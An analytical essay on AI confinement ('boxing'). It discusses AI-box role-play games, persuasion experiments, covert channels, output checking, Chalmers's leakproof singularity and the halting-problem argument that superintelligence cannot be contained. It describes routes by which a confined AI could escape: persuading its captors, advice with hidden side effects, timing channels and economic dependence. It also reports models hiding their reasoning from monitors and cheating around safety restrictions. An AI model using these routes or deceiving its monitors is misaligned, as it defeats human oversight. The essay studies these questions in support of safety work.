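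Other rules deny the gatekeeper options that real captors would have. He must keep talking until the time is up, and he can't consult friends or insist that the AI convince a committee. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper can't then object that it killed the patients. This fairly represents a machine that can fake any result, but it means the gatekeeper can never catch the machine faking one.

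The rules also exclude Vinge's scenario. Only a voluntary release counts as a win, so the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, even though a real AI could obviously use it to get loose. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI could also win with a "Trojan Horse gift" and a third person would judge whether it had, but he said he had no time to run it. His games therefore tested only persuasion, and without any speed advantage, since both players thought and typed at human speed.

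In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three wins in five games, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

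Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games mentioned by Bloom and Multicore in *AI Boxing (Containment)*. He set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Corwin also got out in many of his games but not all. Another AI player described losing in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*. The gatekeeper in that game had found it uninteresting. One commenter's plan for playing gatekeeper was to give the same polite refusal to every offer, which would mean "being bored for two hours".

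### What five secret games can show

Nobody has published the conversations from Yudkowsky's games. His rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop people from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. His concern is reasonable, because an argument that moved one person after two hours of conversation may look weak to someone who only reads it afterward.

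Because the transcripts are secret, though, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something a real machine could say or to something peculiar to the game. For instance, a gatekeeper who already worried about AI might have released the player so that other people would take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky says that he used no bribes and no clever trick, and that he "just did it the hard way", but outsiders can't check this either.

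Yudkowsky meant the games to answer people who could not imagine changing their minds, and one honest release is enough to show that such people can be wrong about themselves. Five games can't show how often this would happen. Three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent even if the games were a random sample, which they weren't. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, but he thought the three who offered large sums were mostly curious.

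Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came when thousands of dollars were at stake, which might mean that people resist better when they have something to lose. It might also be luck. A player who wins 60 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of losing at least two games out of three. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

A real captor would have to hold out for years, instead of the gatekeeper's two hours, against a machine that might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. He might also have good reasons to release it, if he thought it was friendly and could save lives. But he could, as another commenter on the frustrating game proposed, answer "That sounds plausible", sleep on it and ask other smart people what they thought. The games are quite good evidence against trusting one confident person to keep the machine confined, but much weaker evidence about an organization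 that requires several people to agree and gives them time.

### Feynman's parable of the visitors

Carl Feynman described a different kind of persuasion on June 15, 2001, in a message to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the Singularity. Another member had imagined spending thirty minutes with the confined machine without a key to the box. Feynman agreed that people could easily hold a machine they never meant to release, but said they would eventually want to release a friendly one and would need a way to decide when.

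In his story, the captors let in one visitor at a time. The machine is always nice and never asks to leave. The first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets advice that saves her marriage, and the third gets a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers). The fourth gets spiritual insights that bring peace of mind to thousands of followers, and the fifth gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia.

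Then the visitors want more. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the captors will let the machine run a mutual fund, and the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone. The mathematician wants to write to it. The guru's followers hold a vigil on the lawn, and the pharmacologist asks the captors to give it a chemistry lab, a brain scanner and some patients. If the captors still refuse, their board of directors may overrule them, the government may step in, or an employee may steal a backup tape. Once the machine is out, it has money, followers and a worldwide reputation. Feynman says this is fine if the machine stays nice, but otherwise nobody can do anything about it.

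This story is a case of persuasion, because the people who release the machine know that they are releasing it, but the machine's satisfied customers do the persuading. A gatekeeper who always refuses can't stop the release, because other people can take the decision away from him. Feynman deliberately gave the machine no special power over human minds, because some members of the list doubted that a machine could have one.

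Testing the advice doesn't help the captors. Mathematicians could check a proof line by line, and a pill could cure people, but each successful test would make the public more eager for the machine's advice. The tests would also reveal very little about whether the machine is friendly or only waiting for a chance to escape.

This is only a story, and Feynman chose gifts that almost nobody could turn down. Governments restrict some useful things that people badly want, such as strong painkillers, although many people get them anyway. The captors could also share the benefits without giving the machine more access, for example by manufacturing the pill but denying the machine the laboratory. That would satisfy the patients but probably not the pharmacologist, who wants the next pill.

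### How well AI persuades people

Researchers have since measured how well AI systems change people's minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in three experiments. Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

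If the finding about tailoring holds for captors, a confined machine may gain less than expected from years of studying its particular captors. The finding about training is mildly encouraging, since captors usually decide how to train their machine. However, the experiments dealt with political opinions, and a captor's decision to release the machine may depend on much more personal things.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes. A control group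 chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every shift in ratings against that group's.

The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practicing with the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

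| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points, more than any group of human persuaders. The people most like a reluctant captor were those who opposed the proposal at the start. Of these, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

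The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Warnings, stakes and speed

These experiments do not show how well AI would persuade captors who are on their guard. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and participants had no reason to think their partner wanted anything from them beyond agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But a warning that the machine may be trying to escape is much stronger than a label. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people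 who knew more about the issue, and captors would presumably know a lot about confinement.

The stakes were low as well. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and the most anyone could give away was a pound. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for decisions that matter more. Nobody can infer from a 13-point shift on an opinion scale how likely a captor is to release a machine when doing so could lead to a catastrophe.

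The effect of speed is harder to isolate. The AI systems averaged 294 words a message and replied in less than a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to 55 words and 92 seconds on average, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered and doesn't clearly support Vinge. Length seems the likelier cause, because the restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well across the groups.

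Vinge also had a different kind of speed in mind, one that would give a confined machine years to think before each message. The restricted AI sent short messages after a delay that software chose at random, and there is no sign that it used the delay to think. A closer test of Vinge's argument would fix message length and vary how long the model could reason before each message. Meanwhile, limiting a confined machine to fifty words a message might remove most of the advantage that these experiments measured.

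When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Captors could use this by requiring a second vote months after the first. Without that delay, the effect would fade too late, since the machine needs them to agree only once.

However, the effect might not fade if the conversations continued. The researchers did not test this, but they note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A machine that needed public support, as in Feynman's parable, would therefore already have an audience.

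### When a slow mind can check a fast one

Captors who distrust the prisoner's arguments can ignore them and check its advice instead. This works better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 times 97 works takes one multiplication. A person who thinks a million times slower than the prisoner can still do that check reliably.

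The best case is a formal proof, an argument in which every step follows from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. A fairly small program can check each step and will reject a false one whoever wrote it, so the captors need to trust only the program and the rules. The prisoner might spend a thousand years of its own time on a proof that the program checks in a minute.

They also have to understand what the proof establishes. Suppose the prisoner supplies a formal proof that the message-sorting program in the earlier example sorts messages as the captors specified. Even a flawless proof about the program would not cover the captors' decision to move their human readers to other jobs. The captors could ask for a proof that using the program is safe, but they would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof, which would require knowing which consequences to worry about.

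Most valuable advice is more like a drug or a reorganization than a theorem. A clinical trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure and detect common side effects that appear during the trial. It won't detect harm that appears twenty years later, or a change in the drug industry caused by everyone buying the drug. Captors can look for particular side effects, but a clever prisoner would choose one they were unlikely to think of.

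The captors may also ask the prisoner to explain its plan, which gives it a chance to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it. Their participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the proportion of its claims that were false. Auditors would be more careful than survey participants and could look things up, but captors would still be wise to test a plan before reading the prisoner's case for it.

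Even when captors know what to look for, checking takes time. Suppose it takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the work. In an hour of outside time, a prisoner that thinks *s* times faster than its captors does *s* hours of work, which takes *c* × *s* hours to check. One captor can keep up only if *c* is no more than 1/*s*. If checking takes a hundredth of the time that the work does, and the prisoner is a million times faster than its captors, an hour of its output takes 10,000 hours to check, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a machine can check them, which brings *c* close to zero in human time.

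The captors could limit how much they accept from the machine, for example by asking for one plan and spending five years checking it. But then they would get useful work only as fast as they could check it, which would waste nearly all of the machine's speed and put them under constant pressure to check less.

### When a company doubled its code

Software companies already face this pressure, though at far lower speed ratios. Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January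 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
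| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before but couldn't keep up with the increase. The total had tripled, so the 21 percent that people commented on was about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Near the end of the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

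Developers were still careful with some of the AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those marked as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. But the same paper cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, most pull requests that people wrote with AI also closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

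The company doesn't seem to have suffered for it, at least in the short run. The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. Perhaps the code was good enough to justify less human review. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems, and that the company was an unusually favorable place to adopt AI.

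The measures would also miss the kind of side effect Vinge had in mind, since developers undo a change only when they notice something wrong with it.

The company had no particular reason to distrust its tools, and it could usually have repaired a bad change. Captors who feared their machine would probably review its work more thoroughly and accept slower progress. But this company's developers had only doubled their output, nobody was trying to deceive them, and human review had already fallen behind within ten months.

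## Whether a useful prison can be sealed

Captors who can't keep up with the machine's output could restrict it. If they blocked all of it, the machine couldn't harm them, but it would also be useless. When Vinge called confinement *intrinsically* impractical, he was in effect saying that no amount of output is both safe enough and useful enough. Computer scientists had been working on a version of this problem, for programs with no intelligence, since the 1970s.

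### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Suppose a firm rents a payroll program. The program has to read everybody's salary to do its job, so the firm can't withhold the salaries, but it can try to stop the program from passing them on to its author. Lampson defined confinement as running a program so that it can transmit information only to the customer who called it.

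A dishonest program could leak the salaries in obvious ways, such as writing them to a file that its author can open. Lampson was more interested in the less obvious ways. The author has to see the bill, so the program could encode a few salaries in the amount it charges. It could also vary how busy the computer is, in a pattern that another program on the same computer could read. Lampson called a path like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, a *covert channel*. It may be very slow, but the message will get through reliably as long as the program affects the computer's load at all.

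Under the rule Lampson called total isolation, a confined program never calls any other program, including the operating system. The rule is certain to work, but he rejected it as "quite impractical" because almost any program needs the operating system for ordinary work.

Lampson preferred to let the customer determine what goes into every channel other than the answer itself. For example, the customer would work out its own bill from published prices, so the author would learn nothing new from the amount. If complete enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson thought this might be feasible, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

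Even a perfect solution to Lampson's problem would not stop Vinge's prisoner, because Lampson's rules leave open the channel from the program to its customer, and the prisoner's "helpful advice" would travel through that channel. Lampson noted that a program might not perform as advertised, and thought there was no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He added that a dissatisfied customer could at least use the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. But if sound advice harmed the captors through a side effect, they would have no wrong outputs to use as evidence.

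### Influence without escape

Lampson's remedy can't work on the main channel. If the captors determined in advance what the machine would tell them, the message would be safe, but they would learn nothing from it. According to decision theory, a message has practical value to someone only if some version of it would change what that person does. A machine whose output is worth having must therefore be able to affect what its captors do, however well they confine it.

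This seems to be the sense in which "intrinsically" is right, but it doesn't establish Vinge's conclusion, because a machine can affect what its captors do without getting out. Suppose a laboratory has a list of a thousand alloys it is willing to make and test, and asks the machine which to try first. The answer carries about ten bits of information and might save years of work. A hostile machine could choose a useless alloy, or even the worst one on the list, but it couldn't get the laboratory to make anything its staff had not already agreed to make.

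The captors get this safety by giving up every alloy they didn't think of. They also depend on having judged the thousand correctly, and a machine that picks from many such lists could perhaps steer their research in a direction that none of the lists reveals. Still, captors can adjust how many options the machine may choose among and how carefully they examine each one beforehand. Vinge would have to show that every list short enough to be safe is too short to be useful, which seems doubtful for alloys but more plausible for advice on running a country.

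### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers considered creating an AI inside a simulated world, where it could do as it liked, and studying it from outside before deciding whether to give it access to ours. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists his four rules. People should create AI in simulated worlds, allow "no red pills" (in the film *The Matrix*, taking one lets a character out of the simulation), give the AI no external input, and go slowly. In the talk, he presented this approach as both the most plausible route to machines far beyond human intelligence and the safest.

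In his 2010 paper, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. A simulated world has to affect people somehow to be useful or interesting to them. At a minimum they have to look at it, which lets information out. The people who built it will presumably also have some way to let its inhabitants out, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. A machine that can talk to them could offer to cure diseases and end poverty. One that can't talk but has read human texts could work out how its observers think, then behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

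Chalmers therefore thought people would also have to stop information from getting *in*. They would have to tell the machine nothing about themselves and remove anything from its world that looked designed. Even then, he expected a superintelligence to find clues they had missed, or to plan for the mere possibility that somebody had built its world.

The inward seal reduces the machine's usefulness further. A machine that has no information about human beings can't diagnose their illnesses or repair their economies. It could do mathematics, since a proof that holds in a simulated world holds in this one, but people who wanted a particular theorem proved would have to send in the question. Today's language models already violate the inward seal because they learn from human writing, so following Chalmers's advice strictly would require a quite different kind of machine.

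Speed has almost no part in Chalmers's reasoning. His machine gets out because it can reverse engineer human psychology, which makes it strongly superhuman in Vinge's terms, and the evidence he cites is Yudkowsky's role-plays, where neither player thought faster than the other. He mentions speed mainly as a limitation, since a mind in a simulated world can't outrun the computer running it, and a simulation detailed enough to include the physics of a brain would take a great deal of computing power. Chalmers also says that a superintelligence will almost certainly escape *if it wants to*, a condition Vinge leaves out.

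Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages. Machines only somewhat more intelligent than people might stay confined long enough for their builders to learn what they are like, and a simulation is almost certainly safer than a robot body. If the inhabitants proved dangerous, the builders could leave them in isolation. Chalmers doubted that the builders could simply switch the simulation off, because that would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. A human jailer has the same difficulty, but it rarely comes up in discussions of boxing, where switching the machine off usually seems harmless.

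### Yampolskiy's answer

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed Chalmers's version of the problem and called it the artificial intelligence confinement problem, a name modeled on Lampson's. He also knew Vinge's version, since he quotes the story of the house in another paper. He reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a more secure arrangement. He claimed only that this arrangement might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from the machine.

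*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a later paper by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, reports two of his recommendations: people should never let the AI out of the box, and they could make it harder for the AI to manipulate them by letting it answer only yes or no.

The rule against releasing the machine protects against persuasion, but not against advice that would free it as a side effect. The rule also has to hold for as long as the machine exists, and Yampolskiy expected his arrangement to provide only a delay.

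Restricting the machine to yes-or-no answers sets a limit that its speed can't change. If its captors manage 240 exchanges in a working day and each answer is one bit, the machine can send out at most 240 bits a day, however long it thinks about each answer. At roughly one bit per character of text, that is as much information as a paragraph of fewer than fifty words. Over a year of 250 working days, the limit is 60,000 bits, or about 12,000 words.

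The captors would also have to control the timing of the answers, or the machine could use delays as one of Lampson's covert channels. They choose the questions, and a machine that can only say yes or no can't easily change the subject. The same limit makes it nearly useless for work that needs detailed answers. It could tell a chemist whether a given drug would work, but it would be very little help to a chemist who had no candidates.

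### The case for imperfect boxes

An imperfect box could still be worth having. The longest early treatment of this possibility is a 2012 paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all then at Oxford. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion, begins by agreeing with most of what Vinge said. It supposes a machine that reasons "a thousand times faster than a human", and argues that the machine would be socially skilled partly because it would have time to work out the right response to everything.

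The paper then asks readers to imagine themselves as the oracle, and claims that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out. This is Vinge's thought experiment with a smaller speed advantage and several cooperating prisoners instead of one, and it has the same weaknesses. But the paper concludes that people should still build the box, even though nobody should call a superintelligence safe merely because it is in one.

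The paper's first reason is that a box removes some escape routes, even if not all. A machine with access to a factory could escape in countless ways that nobody would foresee. Without one, it has to work through people. The paper prefers crude barriers to clever ones, because a machine might hack an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". This is a good argument for walls, but it doesn't address Vinge's story, in which the prisoner never breaks anything.

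The second reason is that a safe oracle may be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts for itself. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would never agree on what values an independent AI should have, because each would want it to share their own. But they could all accept the same description of a safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter to the safety of an oracle. The owner's values would still greatly affect what questions the oracle was asked.

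A description that people agree on is also not yet a working specification. The same paper points out that the machine to be confined would be hard to define. The definition would have to cover copies of its program, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave the same way, and sets of smaller programs that together behave as it would.

A third reason is that captors can add other safeguards to a box. For example, they could reset the oracle after each answer, or check a random sample of its answers after it has given them, so that it can't know which ones matter. The paper suggests that a thousand exhaustive checks would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. They would show how trustworthy its answers usually are. If a thousand random answers are all sound, the captors can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of the rest are bad. But if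 the oracle has answered 100,000 questions, that still allows for nearly 300 bad answers. One carefully chosen bad answer may be enough, and a sample of a thousand would have only a one percent chance of including it.

The checks also make an oracle less useful, because they work only on questions that people could eventually have solved themselves. Such an oracle would still be valuable for the time it saved, but it wouldn't be the source of wholly new knowledge that people usually imagine.

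The paper also raises other doubts. Even a yes-or-no oracle could use its answers to push human development in a direction it chose. An oracle might also design technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. A box does nothing to prevent this dependence, which requires neither deception nor escape and happens sooner the better the oracle is.

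Bostrom returned to the subject two years later, in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on the control problem, his term for the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence acts in people's interests. He divided the methods into two classes. *Motivation selection* means trying to give the machine acceptable goals. *Capability control* means limiting what it can do, and boxing is one of four kinds. The others are incentives, where people control some reward the machine seeks; stunting, where they give it poor hardware or data; and tripwires, which shut it down if it shows signs of becoming dangerous.

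Each kind of capability control has its own weakness. A machine working for a reward may not trust people to deliver it, or may worry that they won't recognize that it has earned it. Stunting is the only kind that directly slows the machine, and it does so by making the machine worse at its job. Bostrom thought boxing couldn't fully guarantee safety if the machine had even a minimal channel of communication. He treated capability control as a temporary help at best, to be used while people work out how to give the machine the right goals.

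### How long the box has to hold

Bostrom and Vinge may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Vinge argued that a prison would fail eventually and Bostrom wanted one only for a while. Suppose the machine has a one percent chance of escaping in any given year. The chance that it escapes within ten years is a little under 10 percent, which might be acceptable if people used the decade to learn how to make such machines safe. Within 69 years, the chance rises to 50 percent. Whether the prison is practical depends on how soon people can stop relying on it.

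Vinge's premise that the machine thinks much faster than its captors seriously weakens the case for temporary confinement. Suppose an obstacle takes the machine a hundred years of thinking to overcome. If it thinks fifty times faster than its captors, they have two years. At a thousand times faster they have about five weeks, and at Vinge's ratio of a million they have 53 minutes. Temporary confinement is worthwhile only if people can do something useful before it ends, and they can't do much alignment research in 53 minutes. Obstacles that take up outside time, such as a limit on the number of exchanges, would hold up much better against a fast machine than obstacles that only require thought.

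Delaying an escape can even make things worse. If a machine is growing steadily more powerful, is certain to escape eventually, and will do more damage the more powerful it is when it escapes, its captors would be better off with a weak box or none. A stronger box would give the machine more time to gain power before it got out.

The reasoning is valid, but its assumption that escape is certain should be questioned first. If an escape today would do one unit of damage and an escape in ten years would do a hundred, the stronger box is worth having only if it brings the chance of an escape below one percent. That standard is demanding but not impossible. The captors could also hold the machine at its present level while they study it. They would then lose only the benefits of a better machine by waiting, though competitors might not let them wait. And if people learn anything during the delay,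 they may be better prepared for an escape in ten years.

But this does count against the common practice of building a stronger box and then feeling safe enough to put a much more capable machine in it. A company that does so may end up no safer than before.

### The theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* gives a mathematical argument based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question for every program.

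The usual proof starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is that the program would stop and stopping if the answer is that it would run forever. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts it will do, so the procedure is wrong about at least one program.

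Alfonseca and his colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure, Harm, always determines correctly whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, where nobody knows whether *T* will stop.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something that certainly harms people.
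4. *T* only calculates and has no effect on the outside world, so the new program harms people if *T* stops and otherwise does not.
5. Give the new program to Harm. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops.
6. This would work for every *T* and every *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Nobody has to run the dangerous program for the proof to work. It only has to be a program that someone could write.

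The paper counts a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. It assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program and do at least one thing that harms people. A perfect strategy would then have to judge whether each possible program is harmful, which the theorem rules out.

### What the theorem leaves open

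The theorem depends on the condition that the strategy must let the machine act whenever it is harmless. A guard who refuses every program never lets a harmful one through, and neither does a guard who allows only programs that someone has correctly proved harmless. Both will turn away some harmless programs, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem rules out a guard who never makes a mistake in *either* direction. This is an exact version of the dilemma between safety and usefulness, but only for captors who insist on perfect safety without giving up a single harmless program. Real captors would be satisfied if the programs they could safely allow were useful enough.

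Captors also have only one machine to judge. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system, and in practice it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable even in principle.

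CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs. People can follow any set of instructions with a pencil and enough paper, but they mostly do things for a reason, and a machine could do the same. Its builders could even design it not to run arbitrary programs. This is logically right, but by 2026 AI agents routinely wrote and ran their own programs, because that made them far more useful. Operators can still limit how long each program runs. A program with a time limit always stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise, but the operators would still have to work out whether its results were harmful.

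The paper's own example, the *busy beaver*, shows how hard it can be to inspect even a tiny program. On a very simple abstract computer, a busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols among all programs of its size that eventually stop. The best program known with five internal states, which two researchers found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When the paper came out, nobody could be sure this program was the champion, because about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did.

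Three years later an online collaboration resolved all of them and confirmed the champion with a computer-checked proof. No method settles the question for programs of every size, but people settled it for this size. That took decades, and at six states they ran into a program whose behavior depends on an unsolved problem much like the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers. A superintelligent machine would be enormously larger than a busy beaver. Size alone doesn't make a program harder to understand, since engineers can write large programs that others can follow, but nobody has written a neural network that way. Builders train the network first and then try to find out what they have made.

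The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* calls containment impossible in principle. The published version says this only of "total containment", and adds that people may find approximate solutions with an error rate that is as small as they like but never zero. Most engineers would welcome such an error rate. The paper also acknowledges that people use smartphones even though nobody has proved that opening an application on one won't start a nuclear war.

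But a checker's average error rate isn't the captors' chance of being fooled if the prisoner chooses which program to submit. If the checker wrongly passes one program in a billion, a random program is very unlikely to get through by mistake, but a clever prisoner would look for one that does. It might not find one, especially if it couldn't examine the checker or try again after a refusal.

The theorem does not cover physical confinement. It concerns whether captors can predict harm, and someone can lock a door without predicting what the person behind it would do. The proof even assumes that isolation is possible, because step 4 requires that *T* can run without affecting anyone.

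The theorem is relevant to the plan of having one machine guard another. The paper concludes that people can't use one AI to *guarantee* that another poses no catastrophic risk. They might still use one to make the risk much smaller, which is all Drexler hoped his many different checkers would do.

None of this supports Vinge's argument in particular. The theorem would apply equally to a machine that took a century over each step, and it doesn't include captors whom the machine could advise or deceive. Computability theory is about whether a procedure would ever reach the right answer, however long it takes, while Vinge's captors need to know whether they can reach it before the prisoner does. A theorem about his problem would have to compare the work of checking a machine's output with the work of producing it, and show that checking always takes too much work for any output worth having.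 Alfonseca and his colleagues don't attempt this, and some outputs, such as formal proofs, are easier for the captors to check than for the machine to produce.

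## Rules instead of walls, and competition among captors

Captors who could check everything the machine produced might still choose not to, because a rival who checked less would get more out of a similar machine. Vinge makes this kind of argument in one sentence, and only about confinement by rules. He thought that rules "strict enough to be safe" would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous kind.

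The argument is about the captors' incentives, so it would apply even to a machine that thought no faster than they did and had no wish to leave. Somebody would still gain by building a version without the rules. In the story of the house, the captors have no competitors, and their mistake is to act on what they read. Captors with competitors could recognize every trick and still remove the rules themselves, or lose to someone who had.

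### What rules cost a machine

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. Suppose a city asks a machine under this law where to build a hospital. Every site leaves some people farther from an emergency room, so on a strict reading the machine can't recommend any of them. It can't decline to answer either, since having no hospital would be worse. The builder has to relax the law to permit acceptable risks, and somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. Vinge seems aware of the problem, since he imagines a servant who grants "every safe wish (whatever that means)".

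But a machine can be clearly inferior to another and still be good enough. By Vinge's own figures, a servant with a thousand times its owner's capabilities could satisfy its owner's wishes and have 99.9 percent of its time left over. If an unrestricted machine were twice as capable, a doctor who wanted a correct diagnosis would hardly notice the difference, but a trader competing against its owner would notice immediately, because the faster or cleverer trader takes the profit. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest for markets, wars and research races, where people need to outdo their rivals.

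Vinge also assumed that builders could install strict rules but would choose not to for the sake of performance. But in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also makes it better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety restrictions. Some internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it.

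Outsiders can't check most of these claims, but OpenAI has publicly conceded part of the point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what people intend. Even a developer with no competitors could therefore end up with a machine that breaks its rules.

### "Someone else will get them first"

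Vinge had already used competition to argue that nobody could prevent the Singularity. He mentions stories, citing Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which laws forbid "a machine in the form of the mind of man", and replies that such a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". That argument requires only one capable builder who ignores the ban, but the claim about rules requires that the people who buy or use the machines prefer unrestricted ones, which is not always true.

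The same reasoning extends to physical confinement, although Vinge doesn't say so. Captors who keep their machine off every network and read each message get less from it than competitors who connect theirs to a laboratory or a bank account, so they have a reason to give it more access to the outside world even if it never asks. More secure confinement wouldn't help, because the captors themselves would be loosening it.

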